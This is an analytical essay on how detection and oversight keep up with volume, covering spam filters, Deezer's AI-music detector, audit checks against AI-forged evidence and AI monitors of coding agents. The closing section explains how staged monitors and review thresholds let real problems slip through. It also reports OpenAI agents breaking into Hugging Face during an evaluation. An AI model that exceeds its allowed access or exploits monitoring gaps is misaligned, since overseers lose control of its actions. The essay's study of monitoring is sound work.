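*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year. Spammers and the merchants they advertised took in only about $200 million worldwide. dotat.at puts the part that fell directly on users at $14 to $18 billion, which leaves roughly $2 to $6 billion for everything else, including filters and servers. Rao and Reiley point out that the losses would have been much larger if firms had not already invested in filtering.

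Most of the cost of developing a spam filter is the same for a thousand users as for a billion, and a large provider also sees more spam to learn from. A working-paper version of Reiley and Rao's *The Economics of Spam* suggests that these economies of scale helped concentrate email among a few companies. Email as a whole may therefore keep up with spammers even though a small provider could not.

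Large language models could make filters better but also much more expensive. Suppose a model could read an email for a hundredth of a cent. Reading a million emails would cost $100, two to five times what spammers paid to send that many in 2012, and reading the 15 billion messages that Gmail blocks each day would cost $1.5 million. A provider would do better to reject most spam with cheap checks and use the language model only for doubtful messages.

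Language models may help least with those doubtful messages. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) tested Qwen-2.5-72B and Gemini-3.1-Pro on 3,300 real emails and 19,800 AI-written variants. Without special training, both were good at detecting phishing but struggled to separate spam from valid email. A message that asks for a password under a false name is phishing whoever receives it, but whether a shop's weekly newsletter is spam depends on whether the recipient wants it, which can't be determined from the text. The models' results also depended on whether they saw the email's metadata, such as its sender.

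### Making senders identify themselves

Email providers have also placed requirements on senders. In 2022 Google began requiring some form of authentication, a technical check that a message comes from the domain it names. Gmail users then received 75% fewer unauthenticated messages, according to Kumaran. Since February 2024, anyone sending 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts has also had to let recipients unsubscribe with one click and keep spam reports below a threshold.

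The new rules cut unauthenticated messages by 65%, or 265 billion in 2024, according to Google figures in Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. Valimail sells authentication services, so it has an interest in the result. The reduction is about 720 million messages a day, or about 5% of the number Gmail was blocking daily in 2023. Not all of those messages were spam, and some senders will have started authenticating. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* says enforcement became stricter in November 2025, with temporary and permanent rejections.

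Authentication ties a sender's reputation to a domain. It doesn't show that the sender is honest, since a spammer can register a domain and authenticate it, but once that domain has a bad reputation, the spammer has to buy another and start again. Most of the burden falls on those who send the most, and an ordinary person writing to a friend pays nothing.

### AI music on Deezer

Deezer, a French music streaming service, has published unusually detailed figures on machine-made uploads. It has used its own AI detector since January 2025. It labels albums it identifies as fully AI-generated and excludes their tracks from automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists, but people can still find them by searching.

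The table combines figures from The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026), The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026) and Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). The last column follows from the other two.

| | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | Other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 |
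| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| June 2026, at peak | 90,000 | just over 50% | just under 90,000 |

AI uploads to Deezer grew ninefold while other uploads hardly changed, so AI tracks are adding to human music rather than replacing it. Deezer now has to check about 1.8 times as many tracks as in early 2025. In October it was still receiving nearly 90,000 AI tracks a day, and they made up more than half of deliveries on peak days, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026).

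AI-generated tracks account for only 1 to 3% of listening on Deezer. Up to 85% of their streams were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% across the whole catalogue. At the 85% rate, genuine listening to AI music would be less than 0.5% of all streams. In a typical fraud, someone uploads thousands of songs and has bots play them to collect royalties. Deezer doesn't pay royalties on streams it detects as manipulated.

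Deezer attributes the low share to its ban on recommending AI tracks. The ban probably helps, but Deezer hasn't published a comparison with a period or group of users without it. Many new songs find few listeners whoever makes them, and most AI tracks have no fans, label or concerts behind them.

Evidence from other services is suggestive at best. The Star reports that AI bands on Spotify generate millions of streams without telling listeners how they made the music. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. This figure isn't comparable to the 1 to 3% and doesn't show that people on other services listen to more AI music, because it counts anyone with even one such track. If one saved track in a hundred were AI-generated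 and people saved tracks at random, someone with 84 saved tracks would have a 57% chance of having at least one.

The ban on recommending AI tracks also does little against fraud, because a bot can play a song that Deezer never recommends. That may be why uploads kept growing after the ban began. Losing royalties does hurt fraudsters, but withholding them depends on detecting fake listeners rather than AI music. If the 2025 fraud rates still apply, AI tracks account for at most about a third of fraudulent streams on Deezer, so even a perfect detector of AI music would miss the rest.

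Deezer has since acted to limit its costs from AI uploads. In April 2026 it stopped storing high-resolution versions of AI tracks, according to its *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026). In July it announced that it would delete AI tracks used for fraud and those that nobody had streamed for six months. Like ending Brazil's dormant tax suits, deleting unheard songs greatly reduces the total but changes little for listeners.

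### How the detector works

Deezer detects AI-generated music by the traces that generators leave in the sound. A typical generator first produces a compressed version of a song, with far fewer numbers per second than finished audio, and then expands it in several stages. Many generators expand it with transposed convolutions, which spread each number over several neighbouring points using the same small set of weights. This repetition adds faint tones at regularly spaced frequencies.

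Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, summarise the mathematics, which researchers at Deezer had worked out earlier. If a stage receives f numbers a second and produces k times as many, it leaves

⌊k/2⌋ + 1

peaks in the sound's spectrum, spaced f apart. The brackets mean rounding down. A stage that turns 4,000 numbers a second into 16,000 has k = 4, so it leaves three peaks, at 0, 4,000 and 8,000 hertz. Several stages together produce a more complicated pattern. The positions of the peaks depend on the generator's design and not on the music it learned from, so two generators with the same design leave the same pattern.

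The research version of the detector measures how much energy a track has at each frequency, averaged over time. It subtracts the smooth part of the resulting curve, which comes mostly from the music, and keeps the narrow peaks between 5,000 and 16,000 hertz. A simple statistical model then tests whether the peaks match those of a known generator. The method takes little computing power, which is essential for a service that receives about 180,000 tracks on a busy day.

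In a 2025 survey for Deezer, 97% of respondents couldn't tell two AI songs from one real one in a blind test. Human review is therefore a poor fallback when detection software is unsure. A musician who disputes an AI label would need other evidence, such as recordings of the separate instruments.

Deezer says its system is 99.8% accurate, missing about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flagging fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. At 90,000 AI tracks and 90,000 human tracks a day, it would miss about 180 AI tracks and wrongly flag fewer than nine human ones. Deezer applies its AI label to whole albums to reduce errors further, since a mistake about one song matters less when the software can also examine the others.

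### How it might fail

Those rates depend on which songs are in the test. In *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, Deezer researchers Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025) reached 99.8% accuracy with an early detector but warned that altered audio and unfamiliar generators could cause problems.

Changing a song's speed is enough to defeat the simplest version. Playing a track 10% faster raises every frequency by 10%, so a peak at 8,000 hertz moves to 8,800, where the detector isn't built to find one. Dugelay and colleagues measured the effect with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector and near 0 for one that finds almost nothing. On songs from a recent version of Suno, a popular generator, the earlier Deezer method scored 0.998 on unaltered tracks and 0.008 after speed changes. Anyone can make such changes with free software, and many people speed up songs for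 TikTok without meaning to evade a detector.

Two of the paper's authors work at Deezer, and the team found a neat solution. On a logarithmic scale, multiplying every frequency by 1.1 moves the whole pattern sideways by the same distance, because

log(1.1 × f) = log(f) + log(1.1).

The new detector slides the known pattern along the scale until it finds the best match. After training on speed-altered songs, it scored 0.986 on altered Suno tracks and estimated the speed change with an average error of 0.0004. But it scored only 0.279 when the team shifted the pitch without changing the song's length. It still ranked most AI tracks above human ones in that test, so a lower threshold might catch many of them. The team hasn't yet tested other common changes, such as compression.

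*MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison, tested 11 detectors on a collection of 361,166 tracks and found the same weakness. Deezer's published method averaged 97.6% accuracy across unaltered AI and human tracks, but it missed 93.6% of AI tracks after changes to pitch or timing, and 36.8% of human songs that an AI had remixed.

Another detector, AST, missed only 4.2% of AI tracks after the same changes to pitch or timing. But it wrongly flagged about 20% of human tracks uploaded before 2010, when today's generators didn't exist, compared with 5.6% for Deezer's method. Several detectors with almost perfect scores in the main test flagged more than 40% of those old tracks. They had apparently learned what the human music in their training data sounded like and treated other human music as fake. A platform that chose its detector by the main test score could wrongly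 accuse thousands of musicians of using AI.

The other danger is that detectors miss music from new generators. *ArtifactBench* (Oh, 2026) found that a public version of Deezer's detector caught 97% of Suno tracks and 88% of tracks from its rival Udio, but only 33% from a mixture of nine other sources. It wrongly flagged 2% of human tracks from one archive and 21% of a few dozen that Oh had chosen as difficult. Oh stresses that Deezer uses a different detector on its own service, probably one trained on music from many more generators. Even so, a false alarm rate of 2% would mean wrongly flagging about 1,800 human tracks a day instead of nine.

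Deezer keeps its detector up to date by making AI songs itself and training the detector on them. Its chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, said in Value the Markets' *Music streaming service Deezer adds AI song tags in fight against fraud* that the generators' patterns change constantly, "so you have to update your tool every day". Updating takes little computing once Deezer has examples. Dugelay and colleagues trained their detector in under five minutes on a consumer graphics card. Noticing that a new generator exists is harder, particularly if it is private. Deezer says it has made progress on detecting music from generators it has no examples of, but gives no figures.

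Developers could also remove the traces. Dugelay and colleagues mention an earlier audio generator, MelGAN, whose designers chose settings that weaken the traces, only to improve the sound. A generator that expands its audio in some other way might not leave these traces, and Deezer would then need to find a different one.

Public labels may help fraudsters as well as listeners. Someone can upload a few altered songs, see which ones get no label and use the same alteration on thousands more. For now, most uploaders don't seem to try this, perhaps because a label doesn't stop a bot from playing the song. If Deezer withheld royalties on every labelled track, uploaders would have a much stronger reason to evade the detector. Email providers reduce a similar risk by discarding much spam silently, and designers of monitors for AI agents must also choose how much to reveal.

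### Why removals prove little

Platforms often report how many posts they have removed. That number is the number of bad posts multiplied by the share the platform catches, so it can rise even as more bad posts get through. Suppose a platform receives 100,000 bad posts and catches 90%. It removes 90,000 and misses 10,000. A year later it receives 200,000 and catches 80%, so it removes 160,000 and misses 40,000. Removals have risen by 78%, but the number of missed posts has quadrupled.

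Deezer detected 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025 and more than 42 million between January 2025 and August 2026, which leaves about 29 million for the first eight months of 2026. Even 90,000 AI uploads a day would account for only about 22 million of those. Deezer doesn't explain the difference. It may have found AI tracks among older uploads or changed how it counts, and in either case the total exaggerates how fast AI uploads grew.

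The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish how they use automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and error rate. Those figures are more useful than removal counts, but they depend on how a platform finds its errors. If it counts only successful appeals, it will miss wrongful removals that users didn't appeal and posts that should have been removed but stayed up.

The share of views or streams that goes to bad content is a better measure because it reflects what people encounter. On Deezer, AI music's share of streams stayed between 1 and 3% from April to October 2026 while daily AI uploads rose by about a fifth, which suggests that Deezer was at least keeping up. But that share could have tripled without leaving the range. The figure also covers only the AI music that Deezer detects. If a new generator evaded the detector, AI uploads and their share of streams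 would both appear to fall.

Platforms can check for missed spam by asking people to judge a random sample of delivered messages. This doesn't work for AI music, because listeners can't tell which songs are AI-made. Deezer could instead secretly upload songs from private generators, altered as a fraudster might alter them, and report how many its detector catches. The tests by Liu and Oh come close, but neither tested the system Deezer runs.

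### Moving work to the next stage

A platform can limit its own work by shifting more of it to others. When a detector wrongly labels a song, the musician has to gather evidence and a person has to assess it. Dugelay and colleagues recommend treating detection scores as one piece of evidence for human reviewers, because a false accusation can do lasting damage. That is sensible if detectors wrongly flag nine human-made tracks a day, as Deezer's figures imply. At 1,800 a day and half an hour each, the reviews would take 900 hours a day.

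The problem is more serious when platforms must report what they find. In the United States, they have to send apparent child sexual abuse material to a national hotline, whose staff pass reports on to the police. Suppose the staff receive 1,000 reports a day, can assess all of them, and find that 500 are usable, meaning they contain enough information to act on. Better detection then doubles the reports to 2,000, of which 600 are usable. If the staff can still assess only 1,000 and can't tell in advance which are usable, they will find about 300 a day instead of 500, so the police will hear about less abuse even though the platforms detected more.

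## Auditing: full checks of the books against AI-made evidence

Software that checks every entry in a company's books can flag more items than auditors can follow up, the same problem the hotline staff faced. But auditors have an advantage over courts and complaint bodies, because a listed company needs one audit of its annual accounts and AI doesn't give it a reason to ask for more. AI adds to auditors' workload mainly by making false evidence easier to produce and harder to recognise, so each item takes more work to check.

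### What an auditor promises

An auditor gives reasonable assurance that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement. Reasonable assurance is a high but not absolute level of confidence, and an error or fraud is material if it is large enough to influence investors. For a company that earns $100 million a year, an auditor might treat $5 million as material. An invented customer who accounts for a tenth of sales would affect the auditor's opinion, but a false $80 taxi receipt wouldn't.

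A large company may record millions of transactions a year, so auditors have traditionally tested a sample. They compare each chosen entry with supporting documents, such as an order, a delivery note and a payment. If a share p of all entries is false and the auditor picks n at random, the chance of picking at least one false entry is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

The second term is the chance that all n entries are sound. The table applies the formula to a sample of 300 from a ledger of one million entries.

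| False entries in the ledger | Share of all entries | Chance that the sample contains at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 26% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 3% |

Sampling can find common errors with little work, such as a billing system that keeps miscalculating tax, but it is poor at finding rare fraud. A hundred false entries of $100,000 each would add up to $10 million, twice the threshold in the example, and the sample would miss all of them 97% of the time. Auditors partly make up for this by also choosing the largest and strangest entries, which gives a careful fraudster a reason to keep each false entry small and ordinary.

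The formula assumes that auditors recognise a false entry when they see it. If they do so with probability q, the chance of catching at least one becomes

1 − (1 − pq)^n.

With 1% of entries false and a sample of 300, the chance of catching at least one false entry falls from 95% to 78% if auditors recognise half of the false entries they see, and to 26% if they recognise a tenth. The two lower figures are optimistic because they are calculated as if auditors judged each forgery independently. An auditor who accepts one well-made fake will probably accept others made the same way.

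### Testing every entry

Software can check every transaction, so an audit doesn't have to depend on which ones happen to be sampled. The *Thematic Review* (2025) from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates UK auditors, describes machine-learning tools that scan all of a company's journal entries or sales for unusual patterns. Simpler tools apply rules that the auditor sets, such as picking out every sale that a particular employee processed, or every sale with a shipping date that doesn't match the invoice.

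Suppose such a tool examines the million entries, of which 100 are false. It catches 90 of them but also flags 1% of the sound entries, which adds about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than one in 100 flagged items is false. If a person needs 15 minutes to investigate each item, the full list takes about 2,500 hours, compared with 75 hours for the old sample of 300.

The flags are still useful. If auditors investigated only 300 of the flagged items, chosen at random, they would have a 93% chance of finding at least one false entry. If they spent the same 75 hours on a random sample of the whole ledger, they would have a 3% chance. A tool that is wrong about 99% of the items it flags can therefore greatly improve an audit, as long as auditors use it to choose their sample and don't have to clear the entire list.

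US rules don't specify whether auditors must test every item that data analysis flags or can test a sample. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US-listed companies, revised its rules on data analysis in 2024. The SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024) reports that several commenters raised this question and that the board declined to prescribe an answer. The board said only that the auditor's work must produce enough evidence for the purpose of the test.

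The rules let auditors treat similar items as a group in some cases. The board gives the example of customer payments that differ from invoices because of exchange-rate movements, a difference the contracts allow. If that explained 8,000 of the 10,000 false alarms, about 2,000 would remain. But a fraudster would then want to disguise false entries as exchange-rate differences. Auditors can also shorten the list by making the tool less sensitive, but it would then miss more false entries.

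A clean result also doesn't prove that the records are genuine. Suppose the software compares the quantity on every invoice with the quantity shipped and finds no differences. Both records come from the company, so someone who invents a sale can invent both. The board says auditors may also need to examine a sample of orders and payments that came from outside the company. Testing every entry maximises n but does not raise q, the chance of recognising a good forgery.

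### AI in audit firms before ChatGPT

The best large-scale evidence on what AI does for audit firms comes from the 2010s. Fedyk, Hodson, Khimich and Fedyk (2022) used more than 310,000 employee profiles to count AI specialists at the 36 largest US audit firms from 2010 to 2019. When the share of AI specialists at a firm rose by one standard deviation over three years, its clients became 5% less likely to issue a restatement, which is a correction to accounts they have already published.

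The same increase predicted audit fees 0.9% lower after one year and 2.1% lower after three. It also predicted 7.1% fewer accounting staff after four years. The cuts fell on junior staff, whose numbers dropped by nearly 12%.

Law and Shen (2024), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?*, disagree with the earlier study about jobs. They identified AI specialists the same way but compared 648 local offices of 163 firms from 2011 to 2019. After an office hired its first AI specialist, its number of auditors rose 4.3% relative to offices that had none. They also re-examined the earlier study and found that its result on jobs depended on controlling for both a firm's size and whether it was one of the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). Because those two measures are closely related, including both may have made the effect look more certain than it was.

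An office that hires an AI specialist may have been growing anyway. Law and Shen tried to correct for this by using the local supply of AI talent as an instrumental variable. They also controlled for some local conditions, but the correction is incomplete if cities with many AI specialists also have many fast-growing companies that need audits. None of the 11 audit partners they interviewed thought AI had replaced auditors, but partners have an interest in reassuring their staff.

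The two studies agree that AI improved quality, which is more important here. Law and Shen found fewer serious restatements at offices with AI specialists. These offices also judged more accurately whether a client might go out of business and whether its internal controls were sound. The result on business failure is especially useful because a client's collapse is hard to miss, whereas restatements can fall because nobody discovers the errors.

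Law and Shen cite research in which drones and counting software cut an inventory count from 681 hours to 19. But if counting stock takes 5% of an audit's hours, the whole audit takes only about 5% less time.

### What regulators have found since

The largest UK audit firms could not say whether their newer tools improved audits. The FRC's 2025 review covered BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC and found that none formally monitored how automated tools affected audit quality. The firms mostly counted how many teams used a tool, typically to manage software licences. All six tested tools before releasing them, but only two recorded a tool's limitations on its approval forms.

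The review describes the firms in 2024, when their generative AI was mainly chatbots and other aids for staff, so they may have improved since. A firm could measure quality without much difficulty by planting errors in copies of old ledgers, then comparing how many its teams find, and how long they take, with and without the tool.

In March 2026 the FRC published guidance on generative AI and on agents that carry out several steps by themselves. *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (FRC, 2026) calls it the first from any audit regulator. The guidance's examples include summarising board minutes and reviewing contracts to test whether a company has recorded revenue correctly. The FRC says it was not responding to quality problems it had found, but this is only mildly reassuring because the firms had not been measuring quality.

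US inspection results look much better. Each year the PCAOB inspects some of each large firm's audits and reports how many had a serious deficiency, meaning the auditor gave an opinion without enough evidence to support it. The table uses figures from CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026).

| Inspection year | Big Four audits with a serious deficiency | EY alone |
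|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 26% | 37% |
| 2024 | 20% | 28% |
| 2025 | 8% | 5% |

Inspectors reviewed 64 audits at each firm, and the article puts the odds that luck produced the overall fall from 2024 to 2025 at 1 in 14,000. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been 14 to 17%.

Generative AI probably doesn't explain much of the improvement either. EY credits simpler and more standardised audits, and its results predate the generative and agentic tools it introduced in 2026. The article suggests that the regulator, the PCAOB, may have become more lenient. Under the Trump administration, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees it, replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and required it to shrink its staff. The PCAOB published a staff study to explain the previous year's improvement but none for this larger one.

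The final reports for the four firms were also dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas the year before they all had the same date. The article suggests that some firms persuaded the board to drop findings from the drafts, but describes this as speculation about a confidential process. A change in which audits the inspectors picked could also have lowered the rate. Until outsiders can rule out these explanations, the fall from 20% to 8% is weak evidence that audits have improved that much, and even weaker evidence that AI was the cause.

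### Receipts and invoices made with AI

*Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars* (Gaetano, 2026) reports that employees who faked expense receipts used to rely mainly on templates from dubious websites. Now they mostly use AI. AppZen, which sells software that checks expense claims, found no AI-made receipts among the fakes it detected in March 2025. The AI-made share of those fakes was about 14% that September (ICAEW, *Expenses fraud*, 2025) and 70.8% by mid-May 2026 (Treasury News Network, *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI*).

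AppZen profits when companies worry about fake receipts, and its figures are weaker evidence of fraud than the headlines suggest. A rising share of AI-made receipts among the fakes doesn't show that people are faking more receipts, because they may just be using AI instead of templates. The share also depends on which fakes the software can recognise. AppZen's co-founder says fakes remain an extremely small percentage of all receipts.

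The amounts are also small. PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* reports that AppZen counted 1,471 AI-made receipts from 745 employees at 174 companies, claiming $148,143 in all, or about $850 per company. AI fakes averaged roughly $100 each, compared with $182 for template fakes, apparently because employees want to stay below the amount that triggers a review. One employee submitted 45 fakes averaging just under $50. These sums are a nuisance for a company's expense team but would be far too small to affect an auditor's opinion.

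Managers could use the same technology for much larger frauds. Thornton et al. note that a convincing fake invoice used to take design skill and a lot of time, but AI can produce one in seconds, with details that a trained reader would expect in a genuine document.

An executive who wants to invent $10 million of sales might need 200 invoices of $50,000 each, each with a matching order and delivery note. Preparing 600 consistent documents used to be tedious, and a single wrong date could expose the scheme. With AI, the executive could generate the whole set from one spreadsheet. Auditors have long relied on documents that agree with each other, but that agreement is now weaker evidence that the sales are real.

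There is little evidence that managers are already deceiving auditors in this way. Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year* reports growing concern about technology-enabled fraud among the directors who oversee audits, but their concern does not show how often such fraud occurs. Successful forgeries are also missing from the statistics until someone discovers them.

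Software that looks for signs of forgery will help for a while, as Deezer's detector does with music. Some employees already add fake scanning marks to AI-made receipts so that they look like scans of paper ones. Fraudsters can also buy the same software and keep editing a document until it passes.

### Companies that write for machine readers

Honest companies also adapt when software reads what they submit. Investors increasingly use software to read the annual and quarterly reports that US-listed companies file with the SEC. Machine downloads of these reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to around 165 million in 2016, according to NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

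Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, asked whether companies changed their reports to suit machine readers. They estimated each company's machine readership from downloads and from how many of its shares investors with AI owned. Companies with more machine readers produced reports that were easier for software to process and used less of the language that software scores as negative.

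This comparison alone wouldn't prove that companies were writing for machines, because those with many machine readers might, for example, have had better news to report. Cao and colleagues therefore used a change in how software measured tone. Programs had commonly used Harvard's general list of negative words, which included terms such as "liability" and "tax" that are neutral in accounting. In 2011 the finance researchers Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list of words that are negative in financial writing.

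After that, companies with many machine readers cut back on the words in the new list, relative to negative words that appeared only in the Harvard list. The most plausible explanation is that these companies learned which words lowered their score and avoided them. Better business results should have reduced both kinds of word, and a general fashion for upbeat prose should have affected companies with few machine readers too.

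A second test used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT judges words in context, so swapping a listed word for a synonym is less effective. The tone BERT measured also became less negative where machine readership was high, and the effect was stronger among companies with more to gain from managing their tone. Machine readership wasn't randomly assigned, so other differences between companies could still account for part of the result, but the results for two separate changes in the software were in the same direction.

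The readers in this study were investors rather than auditors, and choosing a milder word is not fraud. But the same tactic would work against an audit tool. If the tool flags large weekend payments, a dishonest manager can split them and make them on weekdays. An audit firm's rules are less public than a published word list, but many finance managers used to be auditors and know roughly what the tests look for. Audit firms can make this harder by changing their tests from year to year and not telling clients which ones they will run.

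### Asking the bank directly

An auditor can check a client's cash balance by reading a bank statement the client provides or by asking the bank. AI makes the statement easier to forge but has little effect on the bank's answer. In a confirmation, the auditor chooses the account, sends the request to the bank and receives the reply directly, so the client has no chance to alter it. Confirmation also takes the auditor no more work when forgeries become more convincing.

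PCAOB (2023) traces the US requirement to confirm receivables, the money customers owe, to 1939. McKesson & Robbins had reported fraudulent inventories and receivables, and its auditors missed the fraud because they had relied on other checks.

A confirmation is reliable only if the auditor controls the process. A client can supply a false address for a customer or recruit an accomplice there to answer. US inspectors keep finding faults in how auditors use confirmations, and the SEC has punished some auditors for losing control of the process. When customers don't reply, the auditor may have to rely on documents that the client holds. Some things can't be confirmed by any outsider. A bank can confirm that $1 million arrived in an account but not that it came from a genuine sale, and nobody can confirm a lender's estimate of how many borrowers will default next year.

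US rules have moved towards direct evidence for cash. For financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025, auditors must confirm cash held by third parties or look it up in the third party's own records. They can no longer rely solely on requests that ask for a reply only if a figure is wrong, since silence may mean nobody read the letter. Many of the larger firms already recommended or required cash confirmations, so the rule changes practice less than it might seem. The American Institute of CPAs, which sets standards for audits of private companies, has proposed a similar change (CalCPA, 2026).

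For other documents, the PCAOB tightened its rules and then partly relaxed them. Many orders, delivery notes and payment records come from outsiders but reach the auditor through the client. For financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, auditors must find out where such electronic records came from and how the client handled them. They must also test either whether the client changed the records or the client's controls over them.

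But the PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) says the regulator will not penalise auditors who skip the test in low-risk cases, provided they first conclude that there is "no more than a remote possibility" that changes have made the information unreliable. PCAOB staff added examples the following month, according to King & Spalding's *PCAOB Staff Issues Guidance on Evaluating the Reliability of External Information* (2025).

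The exception avoids a lot of pointless work. But auditors judge the possibility of forgery largely from experience, much of it from when forgery was difficult. Most of the first audits under the rule will cover 2026 and finish in early 2027, so nobody yet knows how often auditors will use the exception. Auditors are moving towards direct evidence for cash, where they already used it widely, and more hesitantly for the documents that AI has made easiest to forge.

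Combining direct evidence with full checks would bring the greatest gain. If a client's bank gave the auditor access to its records, software could compare every recorded sale with the money that arrived. The executive's 600 forged documents would match each other but not the bank's records. To pass, the executive would have to send real money through the account, which is expensive and leaves traces at other banks. Sales that customers had not yet paid for would still need another check, but that list would be much shorter.

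### Who benefits from the time saved

The company under audit pays the auditor. Suppose AI saves 1,500 hours on an audit that used to take 10,000. The firm could use those hours to investigate 6,000 flagged items at 15 minutes each. It could instead cut its fee by 15% or keep the savings. Investors would generally want at least some of the extra checking, but the company's managers can see a lower fee more easily than a more thorough audit. The same payment arrangement could also weaken outside audits of AI companies.

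Competition makes this worse. A firm that spends the hours on flagged items may lose the client to a rival that offers the discount, unless it can prove that its audits are better. The large UK firms were not collecting the evidence they would need to prove it. Price is not the only consideration, though, because independent directors usually have a say in choosing the auditor and the threat of lawsuits gives firms a reason to be careful.

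In the 2010s, clients seem to have received at most a small part of the savings. Fedyk and colleagues found that fees fell by about 2% after three years while fees per employee rose, which suggests the firms kept much of the gain. Law and Shen found no evidence that fees fell. The partners they interviewed attributed this to the cost of the technology, higher pay and the continuing need to meet audit standards. Restatements became less common in both studies, so some of the benefit reached investors.

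Full checks give audit firms a new way to save money without appearing to. A firm on a fixed fee can set its software to flag very few items and still truthfully report that it tested every entry. Inspectors could catch this by asking how many items the tool flagged, how many of them staff investigated and how many proved to be wrong. They could also rerun the tool at a more sensitive setting and investigate a random sample of the extra items it flags. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (May 2026) reported that dozens of letters had urged the PCAOB to put AI and private equity's growing stake in audit firms at the top of its agenda. The regulator would have to do these extra checks with a smaller budget and fewer staff.

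## AI systems that oversee other AI systems

AI companies have begun to check their own AI systems much as audit software tests every entry in a ledger. They run large numbers of AI agents that edit code, run experiments and do other tasks on their own. People can't review everything the agents do, so another AI model, called a monitor, reviews it and passes suspicious cases to staff. Here both sides are AI systems, often made by the same company.

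Monitoring is one form of scalable oversight, a set of methods meant to let people use AI to supervise AI systems more capable than the supervisor. These methods can work only if the overseer keeps up with both the number of actions the supervised systems take and their growing skill.

### How a monitor works

Suppose a company asks an agent to speed up a slow program. The agent opens files, edits code, runs tests and writes out its reasoning. Partway through, it opens a file of passwords that the task doesn't require. The monitor receives the record of the agent's actions and reasoning, scores how suspicious it looks, and alerts a person if the score passes a threshold. That person decides whether opening the file was a harmless mistake or a reason to stop the agent.

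In March 2026, OpenAI described a system that used its GPT-5.4 Thinking model to review the sessions of internal coding agents after they ended (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that the system had analysed tens of millions of sessions in five months. None set off the most serious alert. About 1,000, or about seven a day, set off a moderate alert that a person had to review, and many of these came from staff testing the system.

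Such a small number of alerts could mean that the agents rarely misbehaved, that the monitor missed a lot, or that it did not cover the riskiest activity. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company's monitoring had not covered every training run or every use of its models with tools.

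OpenAI then expanded the system and divided it into stages. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of one). They pass possible problems to larger models, which examine the agent's actions, reasoning and whole session. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before people respond: the detectors, a model that reviews what they flag, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation.

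Reviewing in stages reduces the computing needed. If a full review takes four times as much computing as the action under review, reviewing every action would add 400% to the total. If a first check that uses almost no computing sends only 5% of actions to full review, the full reviews add 20%. OpenAI also estimates its monitoring overhead at 20%, although it doesn't publish the split between stages, and the overhead varies a lot by type of work.

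Linear probes, simple formulas that score a model's internal activity, are a realistic first check because they need almost no additional computing. In tests described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, they performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model. But the researchers tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safeguards, and not on agents at work. They also wanted further tests against attackers who adapt.

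### Ten million actions a day

A company can increase computing for its monitors in proportion to its agents' computing, but it usually doesn't increase its staff at the same rate. If the agents take ten million actions a day and the monitor flags 0.1% of them, staff have 10,000 cases to review each day. At ten minutes each, that is about 1,670 hours of work, or about 280 people reviewing for six hours a day. As with a platform's moderators, if the number of actions doubles, the flag rate must halve to 0.05% for the same staff to keep up.

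Raising the threshold would quickly halve the flag rate, but the monitor would miss more harmful actions, just as a less sensitive audit tool would miss more problems. Capacity grows only if the monitor gets better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones.

More automated stages can do part of that sorting. Suppose nearly all of the 10,000 flags are false alarms, and a second model dismisses 95% of the false alarms but keeps 90% of the real problems among the flags. Staff then have about 500 cases a day. But if the original monitor caught 90% of the real problems, only 81% of all real problems reach a person. With four stages that each keep 90%, the figure falls to 66%.

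People can check the automated stages by reviewing a random sample of the cases those stages dismissed. If reviewers find no real problem in 300 of them, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of dismissals are wrong. The sample can stay the same size however many actions the agents take, so the check doesn't take more work as the company grows. But with 9,500 dismissals a day, an error rate just under 1% could still mean nearly 95 missed problems a day. To be equally confident that the number is below one a day, reviewers would have to find no problems in about 28,500 dismissed cases, which is every dismissal for three days.

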